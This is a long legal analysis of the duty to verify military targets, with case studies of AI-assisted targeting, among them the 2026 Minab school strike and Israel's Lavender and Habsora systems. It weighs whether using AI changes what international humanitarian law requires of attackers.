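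Estimates of the work a check requires need the same care. The army only has to review each person before attacking that person, so it doesn't have to finish the 39 days of review in the worked example before its first attack. If it considers 100 names a day, ten minutes each comes to about 17 hours of work, which two analysts can manage. On average, 35 of the 100 names will be civilians. Suppose a 20-second glance catches one error in ten and a ten-minute review catches half. Each day, the longer review then spares about 14 more civilians, but it takes about 16 more hours of work and wrongly rejects perhaps three fighters. An army with two analysts to spare would find it very hard to call the longer review infeasible.

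One of +972 Magazine's sources, an intelligence officer quoted by the news site Common Dreams, said it was not worth investing "manpower and time" in checking whether a suspected junior militant was a legitimate target. "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target," he said. He was weighing the effort of checking against the value of the target. Under Wolf's test, he should have weighed it against the number of civilians the check would spare. The target's low value is a reason to check more, since an army loses little if a junior militant escapes while an analyst looks again.

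### Does the test fit "everything feasible"?

Given that definition, Wolf is right that cost must count for something, but it is less clear that a check stops being feasible as soon as its costs exceed its benefits. "Practicable" ordinarily describes what someone can do, whether or not it is worth doing. The drafters deliberately replaced "reasonable" with "feasible", and an open-ended comparison of costs and benefits looks much like a test of reasonableness. The Protocol does use "reasonable" in Article 57(4), which requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, and the *Tallinn Manual* treats this as a different standard from feasibility. That difference would be hard to explain if "feasible" meant only that the benefits exceed the costs.

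Quéguiner reads the duty more strictly. An attacker must use the most effective means reasonably available, must seek more information in case of doubt, and may attack only once convinced that the target is military. This reading depends mainly on whether a means of checking is available, so a commander could not skip an available check merely because he expected it to find few mistakes. The word "reasonably" still allows cost to be considered, and Quéguiner accepts a faster analysis, using criteria set in advance, for targets that appear suddenly.

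The two readings will usually lead to the same result. A check that takes little time or effort is feasible on both, and neither requires a patrol to walk into an ambush to confirm an address. They differ most when nobody knows how many errors a check would catch. An army that has never measured its system's error rate cannot show how much a ten-minute review would help. On a simple balance, it might claim that the review was not worth the delay, and so benefit from its own failure to measure. Wolf partly avoids this result by listing measurement of the error rate as the first possible precaution.

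The better reading probably combines the two. An attacker should carry out every check that its people and equipment allow, unless it can identify a military disadvantage serious enough to justify omitting one. This reading gives effect to the word "everything" without ignoring military considerations, and it puts the burden of explanation on the attacker, which has the information. No court has adopted it, and a government that prefers Wolf's balance can cite the same definition.

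### How the test differs from proportionality

Wolf denies that a test comparing civilian lives with military costs is the same as the proportionality rule, though the two sound alike. In a footnote, he writes that a precaution's benefits and costs need not be proportional to each other in the way that rule requires, although someone still has to decide which prevails. The difference remains rather vague because he does not say how to make that decision without some kind of balancing.

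Proportionality concerns an attack on a target already established as military, and weighs the expected harm to people nearby against the advantage of hitting it. Feasibility concerns one more check on whether the target is military at all. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm is excessive, whereas an attacker may go ahead without a check that is not feasible, though Wolf notes that the attack must still meet the minimum requirements of distinction (attacking only military objectives) and proportionality. The ICRC, in a report on a meeting of experts, likewise describes incidental harm as potentially lawful where the attacker has taken all feasible precautions. An army therefore cannot skip an easy check just because the likely harm would not be excessive.

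There is also a practical reason to keep verification separate from the proportionality assessment. When an army mistakes a baker for a militia commander, it counts his death as part of the military advantage rather than as an expected civilian casualty. However carefully staff assess proportionality, they start from the belief that the target is genuine and cannot correct this mistake, so the baker's protection depends on verification.

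### Can anyone compare lives with military costs?

Both weighings face the objection that civilian lives and military costs have no common unit. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, collects several versions of this objection, all made about proportionality. Yoram Dinstein likens the comparison to apples and oranges, and the US manual says it is often between "unlike quantities and values".

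Vestner nevertheless expects AI to make the law more numerical, because programmers need explicit values. He thinks armed forces could calculate whether a check is feasible from its expected success rate and how much it would conflict with military needs. For instance, they might treat a check as infeasible if it had less than a 20% chance of preventing civilian harm and conflicted sharply with those needs. Researchers have already built a model of proportionality that gives numerical weights to civilian harm and military advantage.

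Vestner is probably right that armed forces will use such numbers, but a success rate is a poor guide by itself. A check that catches 15% of errors would fail the 20% test, yet in the worked example it would remove 1,470 civilians from the original list of nominations. Numerical weights do not overcome the objection either, because someone has to choose them, and the software then applies them without showing that they were chosen.

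An army can make many decisions without converting civilian lives and staff time into a common unit such as money. If two sets of features take equally long to compute and find equally many fighters, the army should use the one that flags fewer civilians. If 16 hours of desk work would spare 14 people a day, the army should do the work.

The choice of threshold in the worked example looks much harder after review. The stricter threshold then leaves 3,920 fewer civilians on the list, but also 3,800 fewer fighters. That is nearly one fighter removed from the list for every civilian removed, and the law sets no ratio for weighing one against the other.

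But the rules on doubt may settle the matter before any weighing begins. Vestner argues that any numerical threshold of certainty must be at least 50%, and Norway's formula, "more likely than not", sets about the same standard. The reviewed list at the original threshold easily meets that standard overall, since 78% of the people on it are fighters. The names added by loosening the threshold do not meet it, because they comprise 3,800 fighters and 3,920 civilians, which makes each person slightly more likely to be a civilian. Unless the army learns more about these people individually, it may not attack them even under one of the most permissive standards that any state has published, however great the military disadvantage of letting the fighters among them go.

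## What did the strike on the Minab school show about feasible checking?

A building is easier to check than a list of suspected fighters, because it stays in one place and staff can look at it, whereas each person's status depends on many uncertain signs. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people. American target records still listed the building as part of a naval base about ten years after it had become a school.

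### The strike and the death toll

President Donald Trump told reporters on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran". The next day, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, ProPublica reported. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. A preliminary US military inquiry then found that American forces had carried out the attack, according to two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, conceded in May that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. By September the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

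The missiles hit between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., when at least 170 pupils were in the building. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, counts three missiles, though some later accounts count only two. After the first, the principal reportedly moved the children to a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room.

Estimates of the dead range from 156 to 182. Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* also puts the total at 156, including more than 120 children, and a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. An American official told NPR in March that at least 165 civilians had died, The Intercept reported at least 175 dead, and Iranian state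 media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Iran's foreign minister told the UN Human Rights Council that "more than 175 students and teachers" had died, according to Arab News' *UN rights chief urges US to conclude probe*. The figures of 156 and 157 are probably the most reliable because they nearly agree and include some breakdown of the victims, although the three sources may have used the same local records.

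### How the school stayed on the target list

The record had once been correct, because the building was originally part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), an Iranian military force whose navy still used neighbouring buildings in 2026. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, the Iranians fenced the building off from the compound, removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They also painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to Central Command, did not update its record. Officers at Central Command reportedly took the coordinates for the strike from that record without checking it against newer images.

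Under an existing military procedure, intelligence officers should update old records with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and verify the target again, The New York Times (2026) reported. The newspaper added that Iran's navy had long been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. This helps to explain why the record went out of date, but not why nobody reviewed it once the navy had become a main target of the war.

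An analyst had questioned the assessment as early as 2019, according to public reporting that US Senator Kaine cited in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Kaine, 2026). The analyst's note was reportedly stored in a tool that was not linked to the targeting database, so an officer who opened the target's entry would not have seen it. An officer's doubts about the Belgrade embassy target had gone unheard in much the same way.

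Kaine wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target despite the analyst's concern. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) discusses a television documentary in which a former DIA analyst describes a different failure. He says that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that records went years without review, and that his superiors knew this and considered it acceptable. The two failures need different remedies. If nobody reviewed the record, the agency needed more analysts or a shorter target list, but if people renewed it without looking at a recent image, more reviews of the same kind would not have helped.

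The most damaging allegation came from CNN in July. According to the summary in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the platform in which staff develop targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Anonymous sources told CNN's Zachary Cohen (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*) that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. The Pentagon has published nothing that would confirm or refute this. If the sources are right, the commanders knew that their data were old but not what the building had become, which the check would have shown.

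### The pace of the campaign and the staff cuts

Völkerrechtsblog reports that nearly 2,000 targets were struck in the first four days, while Woodcock and Dorsey report about 5,000 in the same period. That is an average of about 21 targets an hour by the lower figure and 52 by the higher. Nobody could have examined each target from scratch at either rate. But Central Command could prepare its fixed targets before the war, and Iran did not choose when the war began.

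The Pentagon had also been losing people whose job was to protect civilians. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, from The Public's Radio, notes that Congress had created an office there to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians. Lawfare, a legal publication, reported that Hegseth had moved to dismantle the military's arrangements for reducing civilian harm, and urged investigators to consider whether this had helped make the attack possible. Bloomberg later reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry counted staffing cuts among the causes.

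The cuts cannot explain why the record was wrong, because it had been wrong for about nine years when Hegseth took office in 2025, and the analyst had raised the concern six years before he did. The cuts may explain why nobody caught the mistake in the last weeks before the strike, if the people who left would have reviewed this list. Even so, they would be a weak excuse for the United States, because it chose both the size of its staff and the number of targets.

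### What part did AI play?

Central Command used Maven, including its large language models, throughout the opening campaign. Völkerrechtsblog cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude analysed incoming intelligence within Maven and that the system generated target recommendations. Woodcock and Dorsey write that the military had also integrated xAI's model Grok, and cite reports that Grok generated 2,000 of the early targets.

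Officials at first attributed the mistake to human error. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. According to the newspaper's reporting, as quoted by Völkerrechtsblog, early findings described a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime". Just Security also noted that officials thought an AI-assisted system was unlikely to be the source.

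In September Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the unpublished inquiry, attributed a larger role to AI. It reported that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) mentions only AI in its headline, although the article lists the other three causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

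The retired general David Petraeus said at a conference in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. The inquiry was still unpublished when he spoke. His account is consistent with Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site.

These accounts could all be true. People left the record out of date, Maven may have recommended the site partly because of that record, and officers may have accepted the recommendation too readily. Just Security suggests that the software may have "laundered" the old error by making it look like the result of careful analysis. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI turns faulty intelligence into strikes faster and removes the pauses in which somebody might have doubted it. This is plausible and fits experimental findings on automation bias. But no published evidence shows what Maven displayed about the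 school, whether it showed the age of the record, or how long anyone looked at it.

CNN's sources say that the targeting software also contained a correct warning and that senior people overrode it. If the sources are right, better software would not have helped commanders who had decided to ignore warnings to save time.

It is also uncertain whether the strike would have happened without AI. Officers compiling target folders by hand might have copied the same DIA entry. But a slower staff might have produced a shorter target list, which might not have included a minor building at the edge of a naval base.

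### Which checks were practicable?

The public evidence allows a fairly confident answer for most of the possible checks.

| Check | Practicable before the strike? | Would it have revealed the school? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the record with a recent satellite image | Yes, and procedure called for it | Almost certainly |
| Look up the site in online maps and searches | Yes | Very probably |
| Act on the alert about old data | Yes, if CNN's sources are right | Yes, if it led to a recent image |
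| Follow up the analyst's concern | Yes, at any time after 2019 | Probably |
| Compare the target with a no-strike list | Yes | Only if the list included the school |
| Look at the site again after the first missile | Unknown | Possibly |

The case for the first two checks is the strongest. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the separate entrances had appeared by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school also had what Just Security calls a "years-long online presence". Völkerrechtsblog takes up the international lawyer Marko Milanovic's argument that, since journalists identified the building as a school from open sources alone, it is hard to believe that the US military could not have.

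The comparison with journalists is a little unfair, since they knew which building to look at and the military had a long list. But checking the list would have taken a modest amount of time. If comparing one record with a recent image takes half an hour, ten analysts working twelve hours a day could check 1,000 targets, roughly the number that US forces struck on the first day, in just over four days. They could check 5,000 in about three weeks. If the alerts worked as CNN's sources described, the analysts could have started with the oldest records and finished the riskiest part of the list much sooner.

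The same images might also have raised a question about another building in the complex. According to the Post's analysis, new walls separated this building, now a medical clinic, from the rest of the complex in 2022. The Public's Radio reported that satellite images taken after the attack suggest precision weapons also hit a clinic there. It is unclear whether anyone was hurt in it.

A no-strike list names places that forces must not attack, such as schools and hospitals. Lawfare argues that failing to keep these lists up to date could break the law. Checking a target against the list takes very little time, but it only helps if the school is on the list. If staff draw the target list and the no-strike list from the same neglected database, agreement between them proves little.

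Legal review would not have caught the error either. American doctrine places a military lawyer at each level of the targeting process, but a lawyer who reads that a building belongs to an IRGC naval base will conclude that it is a lawful target. Just Security makes this point and treats it as a sign of systemic rather than individual failure. Even without any knowledge of imagery, the lawyer could have asked when someone had last confirmed the description.

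Much less is known about the interval between the missiles. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Just Security asks whether anyone observed the first impact before the later missiles were on their way, or whether the military had programmed them all in advance. If the later missiles arrived within minutes and nobody was watching the site, stopping them may not have been practicable. The checks before launch would then matter more, because the attackers would have known that they could not correct a mistake afterwards.

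Delaying the attack on the school also seems unlikely to have hurt the operation much. Amnesty International found that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 other structures in the adjacent compound. Central Command could have left the one doubtful building out of the first wave and still attacked the other 12. Anyone defending the strike would have to explain why the attack on that building could not be delayed until someone had checked a photograph of it.

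### Did the strike break the duty to verify?

The duty to verify is a duty of effort, so the deaths alone do not prove a breach. Old information may be the best an attacker can get, for example if cloud or enemy defences prevent new pictures. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) is a little quick to treat the use of outdated intelligence as showing a failure to take all feasible precautions, because it does not show that the attacker could have obtained better information.

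Just Security's analysis points out that the target was a fixed installation, that American forces could observe the area, and that unclassified images showed the change of use. It first calls the strike "difficult to reconcile" with the duty to do everything feasible, but its conclusion treats the failure as a violation. The first wording is safer until the inquiry is published, though the evidence for a breach is strong. The United States could rebut that evidence by showing that somebody compared the record with a recent image and misread it, or that there was a serious military reason for not looking, but it has not publicly shown either.

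Another possible defence is that the school was one failure among thousands of targets. The committee on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia took the view that a few failures do not necessarily show that precautions were inadequate. However, nobody outside the military knows how many of the other target records were also wrong, and the former DIA analyst's account suggests that the problem was widespread. Even if few were wrong, that would not show that it was impracticable to check an entry that the system had marked as old.

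Lawyers disagree about whether the mistake also broke the rule of distinction. Just Security treats a strike aimed at a civilian object as a violation on its face, but acknowledges that the United States accepts a reasonable belief held in good faith. Woodcock and Dorsey write that truly accidental attacks do not violate the law, but that relying on data known to be outdated is arguably no accident. The attacker cannot justify the deaths under the proportionality rule. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that the school was the direct object of a precision strike, so the deaths were not a side effect of attacking the base next door.

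The strongest findings came from the UN Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, whose September 2026 report is quoted in Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the United States acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness", and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". The mission found that the Americans meant to hit the building, which is different from finding that they knew it was a school. It also considered the school clearly identifiable, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

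Some lawyers who follow these issues closely were not persuaded by the mission's analysis. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the analysis in its title. One difficulty is the category of crime, an indiscriminate attack. This is ordinarily an attack that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective, and it takes some argument to fit that description to a guided missile aimed at a particular building.

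The main difficulty is the attackers' state of mind. Just Security argues that the statute of the International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence is not enough. The UN mission relied on recklessness, which the committee on the Yugoslavia bombing had also accepted for the crime of unlawful attack. Just Security wrote in March, before CNN reported the bypassed warnings. If CNN's report is accurate, it strengthens the case for recklessness, because the commanders consciously took a risk. It adds less to a case based on knowledge, because a commander can know that data are old without knowing that a building is a school.

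According to Just Security, a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law is more realistic. A prosecutor would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently failed to perform it. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. The offence covers only uniformed personnel, so a civilian analyst or a defense secretary could not be charged with it.

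### What the inquiry has not released

The United States holds the evidence that would settle most of these questions. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report on the strike in April, and Cohen found that Central Command was still holding it in July. Commanders had not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the available imagery and intelligence. One official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay was due to the failures going back years. Another source said both reviews could have run at the same time.

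According to Cohen's sources, the secrecy also meant that only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still striking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. If other records had the same defect, keeping the findings from those commanders is hard to reconcile with the duty of constant care.

Kaine asked the Pentagon how analysts can report concerns and what happens to a target after they do, and the UN mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev. A tribunal that drew adverse inferences from this silence, as the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission did over Mekele, could reasonably conclude that nobody made the missing checks. No such tribunal currently has jurisdiction. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examined the strike's legality in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh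 Tayyebeh Elementary School*, still working from the evidence available to outsiders.

### How Central Command changed its procedures

After the strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). AI is well suited to this task, even though the case involved alleged overreliance on it. Software could compare thousands of records with recent images and pick out those where a fence, a playground or a new entrance has appeared. People would then have to examine only those records. In the example above, this might cut the time ten analysts need for the check from three weeks to a day or two.

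For this to work, the verifying software needs recent images or another source that does not depend on the original record. If it relies on the same DIA entry that led to the nomination, it may repeat the old mistake, like the circular check before the Belgrade embassy bombing. It also needs to recognize civilian sites as well as military ones, because software that has learned to recognize military sites may be much worse at recognizing a school inside a former barracks.

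More alerts will not help if commanders can dismiss them as easily as they reportedly did in February. A stronger safeguard would automatically remove a target from the strike list when its record is too old, and require a named officer to give a military reason for restoring it. Reports of Central Command's changes do not show whether it has adopted such a safeguard.

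## Does using AI raise the level of checking the law requires?

Since Minab, Central Command has had AI checks that most armed forces lack. People who say that AI raises the standard may mean any of three things, so it is unclear whether having these checks obliges Central Command to check more than those forces do.

People who say that using AI raises the level of checking the law requires may mean that the legal threshold rises, so that an attacker who uses AI has to be more certain of a target than one who does not. They may mean that AI makes more checks practicable, so the rule is still "everything feasible" but covers more work. Or they may mean that the attacker also has to check the software itself.

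A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the others. If software can find a recent photograph of a building in seconds, a commander has little excuse for not looking at it. But this does not mean he must be 95% sure of the target when a commander without the software need only be 80% sure.

### Does AI change how certain an attacker must be?

Hardly anyone argues directly that using AI raises the level of checking the law requires. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, endorses the view that most of the rules on precautions are technology-neutral and protect civilians equally whether the attacker uses a bow or a robot. On the rule about choosing weapons, he says that "no additional legal requirement exists" for autonomous weapons. The argument for extra requirements should be even weaker for decision-support AI, because a human still makes the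 decision.

A higher threshold could still follow from the variable standard that Schmitt and Schauss defend, under which the certainty required depends on the situation. An officer who sets the cut-off score for a list of thousands of people usually has time to think, and any mistake he makes will recur throughout the list, so he should probably be surer than a soldier facing a speeding car. But time and scale would matter just as much if clerks had compiled the list by hand.

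Articles 50 and 52, which contain the rules on doubt, do not make the threshold for attack depend on how a suspicion arose. If using AI by itself raised the threshold, a force whose software first drew attention to a man might be barred from attacking him, while another force with identical evidence could attack. The first force might then do better to give up the software, even if it made fewer mistakes with it.

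The threshold could still change gradually through practice. Vestner expects AI to make parts of targeting law more objective and to cause the law to evolve. Once a screen shows that a man is 82% likely to be a fighter, someone has to decide whether that is enough, and governments will find it harder to keep their standard vague. They could settle on a lower figure than civilians would hope.

### Is it enough to check as before?

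The IDF (2024, last updated October 2026) maintain that Habsora and Lavender have not changed the rules for identifying targets. An analyst must examine each suggestion and the sources behind it, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. They say the tools are never the sole basis for a target, "regardless of how accurate they are".

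On this account, the software's suggestion resembles an anonymous tip to the police. If detectives investigate every tip thoroughly, they do not need to know how reliable the caller is, because a bad tip wastes their time but does not send anyone to prison.

However, this works only if the investigation catches nearly all the bad tips. Suppose a review catches half of the wrong nominations and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones. If analysts find the targets themselves and 10% of their nominations are wrong, about 5.5% of the approved list will be wrong. If software finds the targets and 35% of its nominations are wrong, as in the earlier example of a city with 20,000 fighters, the same review leaves a list that is 22% wrong. Software might also nominate more accurately than analysts, in which case the same review would give better results than before, but a force cannot know which is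 more accurate until it has measured both error rates.

The number of nominations matters too. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) accepts that the Israeli tools could be a useful start if the IDF had enough analysts to examine every location that Habsora recommended and each of the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked. At half an hour per person, reviewing the people alone would take 18,500 hours, or about 15 days for a hundred analysts working twelve hours a day. A large intelligence service could manage that in a long war. The IDF's statement gives no figures for staff or review times, so it is impossible to tell whether the IDF carried out such a review.

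An analyst may also be rereading the evidence that caused the software's error. The IDF stress, as reassurance, that the tools only organize existing intelligence and produce none that an analyst could not otherwise obtain. Rereading the same reports is therefore not an independent check. That requires a source the software did not use, and the statement calls for additional sources only where they are relevant.

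Commanders further up the chain may not know that software was involved. A former senior Israeli military official told The Washington Post (in an investigation republished by the NZ Herald) that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether analysts or AI systems had produced a finding. The Post also reported that an internal audit found some AI systems for processing Arabic misinterpreted key slang words. A commander who knew that a finding came from AI, and that the AI could misinterpret slang, could have asked for an Arabic speaker to reread the intercept.

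Michael Schmitt, who co-wrote the study on doubt, defends a more careful version of the view that little has changed. His *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2024) treats the software's output as one input to the ordinary legal test of whether the attacker has reasonable grounds to believe the target is lawful. He thinks critics have taken the reported 20-second reviews out of context. He argues that staff can verify a rocket launcher very quickly but need far more effort to verify that a civilian is taking part in hostilities, and that the review of Lavender's output is only one of several steps. Schmitt has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF used the systems, and he calls reports that analysts accepted whatever the systems produced "especially troubling".

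He is right that a short review at one step proves little if someone else checks the same point later, but most of the later steps he describes check other points. The IDF distinguish identifying a target, which intelligence officers do, from deciding whether, how and when to strike it. A planner who chooses the bomb and estimates the damage to neighbouring flats may assume that the man in the building is a fighter. The second intelligence officer, who has to approve the analyst's conclusion, is therefore the more important safeguard, and the public knows very little about how long that officer spends on each name.

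Treating AI output as "one input" also leaves open how much weight to give it. Staff know roughly how far to trust a blurred photograph or an informant who has lied before, but they can't judge a model's score in the same way unless they know how often such scores are wrong.

### Checking the software as well as the target

Building on this problem in Völkerrechtsblog, Natali Gbele argues that the legal threshold stays the same but that the duty to verify now covers the AI system's reliability as well as the target. She bases this duty on either the rule on verification or the separate rule on choosing means and methods of attack. Under either rule, a commander does not comply merely by putting a human at the end of the process if "opaque or insufficiently validated" software has shaped what that human sees.

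This may be an existing duty applied in a new setting rather than the expansion Gbele describes. Commanders have always had to consider how far they can trust their intelligence. Voss, in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, writes that a reasonable decision requires a fair evaluation of the evidence, including the "sources, data and methodologies" behind an assessment. An AI model is one such methodology, so the existing duty would cover it. If so, Gbele's conclusion is stronger, because a government can accept it without agreeing to any new rule.

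However, AI requires a different kind of checking. An officer can ask an informant how he knows something and whether his last report turned out to be true. Examining a single target nomination reveals very little about a model's reliability, because its error rate can be measured only over many cases where the right answer is known. A major in a targeting cell cannot collect those cases in an afternoon, so most of the duty must fall on the headquarters or ministry that put the system into service. The major's part is to ask for the test results and to be more cautious if there are none.

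Commanders can reasonably rely on radars and satellites they have never audited because engineers have tested the equipment. The objection that software should face no higher standard therefore holds only if someone has examined the software too. Jensen sees no need for new rules, but makes the lawful use of autonomous weapons depend on a rigorous legal review before the state adopts them, and on further reviews if they learn or change in the field. Decision-support AI may never get such a review, because lawyers still debate whether it counts as a means or method of warfare.

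### Do speed and opacity strain the rule?

Other writers doubt that a duty to check the software would be enough. The duty to verify assumes that someone can assess information and challenge it before an attack. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that time pressure, limited human attention and the opacity of the systems can together leave that person with little real influence, even when he formally keeps the authority to decide. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes a decision-maker who applies the law to a representation of the battlefield that he cannot test. The organization wants an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system until states have put safeguards in place.

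A model's opacity matters less when other evidence confirms its output. Commanders cannot inspect an informant's reasoning either. If a model marks a building as an arms depot for reasons nobody understands, and a drone then films soldiers carrying mortar rounds into it, the commander has good grounds for treating it as a depot. If the only evidence that a man is a fighter is a high score, nobody can tell whether the score reflects calls to an enemy commander or to a cousin. The argument from opacity is therefore strong against scoring people by proxy features, and much weaker against software that points to a tank an analyst can then see. It is unclear whether the proposed moratorium would cover that kind of software.

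Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker cannot choose a fast method of warfare and then use the resulting time pressure to excuse missing checks. This applies the usual argument about self-created shortages to software, and it seems right. It also means that the rule can in principle deal with speed, since a force that moves too fast to verify its targets is breaking it.

The greater danger is that people slowly change their minds about what is feasible. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that if high-tempo operations become normal, they may also become the baseline against which lawyers judge precautions. They cite American ambitions to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, reviewing each target for half an hour would require 500 analysts working at once, while reviewing each for two minutes would require 33. A defence ministry could say that only the shorter review is practicable,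 and after a few years of such operations that claim might seem obviously true.

The treaty's wording offers some protection against lax practice lowering the standard. Its drafters chose "feasible" over "reasonable", and what other armies usually do is a natural guide to what is reasonable but a poor guide to what a particular army can do. States outside the Protocol, such as the United States and Israel, are bound only by the customary duty. That duty might weaken if enough governments conducted two-minute reviews and the others raised no objection, so governments that disagree with such reviews have a practical reason to say so now.

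### Must a force use an AI check that it has?

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Cooper of Central Command as saying in March 2026 that AI can turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". If he is right, commanders can less often say that they had no time for a check. A search of old reports that was impracticable when it took two days may be easy when it takes a minute, and the duty to do "everything feasible" then includes it without any change in the law.

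Schmitt finds it "at least arguable" that failing to use systems like Habsora and Lavender would, in certain circumstances, violate the duty to take feasible precautions. The IDF say it is "incumbent" on a modern military to assess and use such technologies, but they do not say that the law requires this.

Whether a duty to use the software makes sense depends on what staff do with it. If they look up a man they already suspect, they might find a forgotten report that clears him, so Article 57 could require that check. It could not require them to search a million people for new suspects, because every civilian in the city would be safer if nobody ran that search, so it is not a precaution.

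Some software is made for checking. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the US Air Force uses a Palantir application with optional AI that can scan documents and other unstructured data for signs that civilians are at risk. The magazine's reporter watched a demonstration in June 2025. Trusilo also thinks AI surveillance could improve the information that goes into no-strike databases.

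Such a feature probably cannot remain legally optional once a force owns it and knows that it works. If the scan takes a minute and regularly finds schools that analysts have missed, an officer who leaves it switched off has not done everything feasible. This follows from the older requirement, which the committee on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia endorsed, that commanders direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets.

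The condition that the force knows the tool works matters because there is no good argument for requiring a force to use a tool that nobody has shown to be helpful. A vendor's demonstration shows only what the tool can do with data the vendor has chosen. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* notes that promises of better compliance with the law are hard to reconcile with the evidence from recent conflicts. A check can also do harm if it raises so many false alarms that staff learn to dismiss them.

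Requiring a tool that can only flag problems with targets is easier to justify than requiring one that can approve them. If it flags a target wrongly, the staff lose some time and may miss a real target. If it misses a school, the ordinary checks may still find it, provided that nobody has taken the lack of a flag as approval.

### The precedent of precision weapons

Lawyers have already debated a similar question about guided bombs. *Precision attack and international humanitarian law*, a 2005 article in the ICRC's journal, observed that as weapons become more precise, the law is interpreted as demanding more of an attacker. A guest post on Just Security suggested that a party with more accurate weapons may bear a higher level of responsibility, especially towards civilians, but acknowledged that a legal obligation to use them routinely would face difficulties.

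Governments have accepted only part of this. Under the German manual, commanders have no general duty to use guided bombs, but a commander who has one ready and no better use for it may have to use it against a target in a crowded street. This is a sensible model for AI checks too, because the duty depends on the particular attack and on what the commander has available.

In one respect, the duty to use software should be stronger than the duty to use guided bombs. Guided bombs are limited in number, so a commander can reasonably drop an unguided one on an isolated bunker and save the guided one for a headquarters beside a hospital. But a force that runs an image comparison on one target can still run it on the next thousand. The main limit is the number of analysts available to look into what the software finds, so a commander who wants to restrict its use would have to show that the analysts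 were too busy with more important checks.

In another respect, a duty to use AI should be weaker than a duty to use an accurate bomb. Engineers can measure a bomb's accuracy on a test range, and that accuracy will be fairly similar in another country. Image software can work well in one place and badly in another. Maven, for example, did badly in snow. Success in the Gulf would therefore be weak grounds for requiring a commander in Norway to use the same tool.

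### Would richer forces carry heavier duties?

If the law requires a force to use the good checks it has, better-equipped forces will have to check more than others. This looks like the unequal law of war that Gabriella Blum considered in 2011, and critics can object that it penalizes an army for investing in technology.

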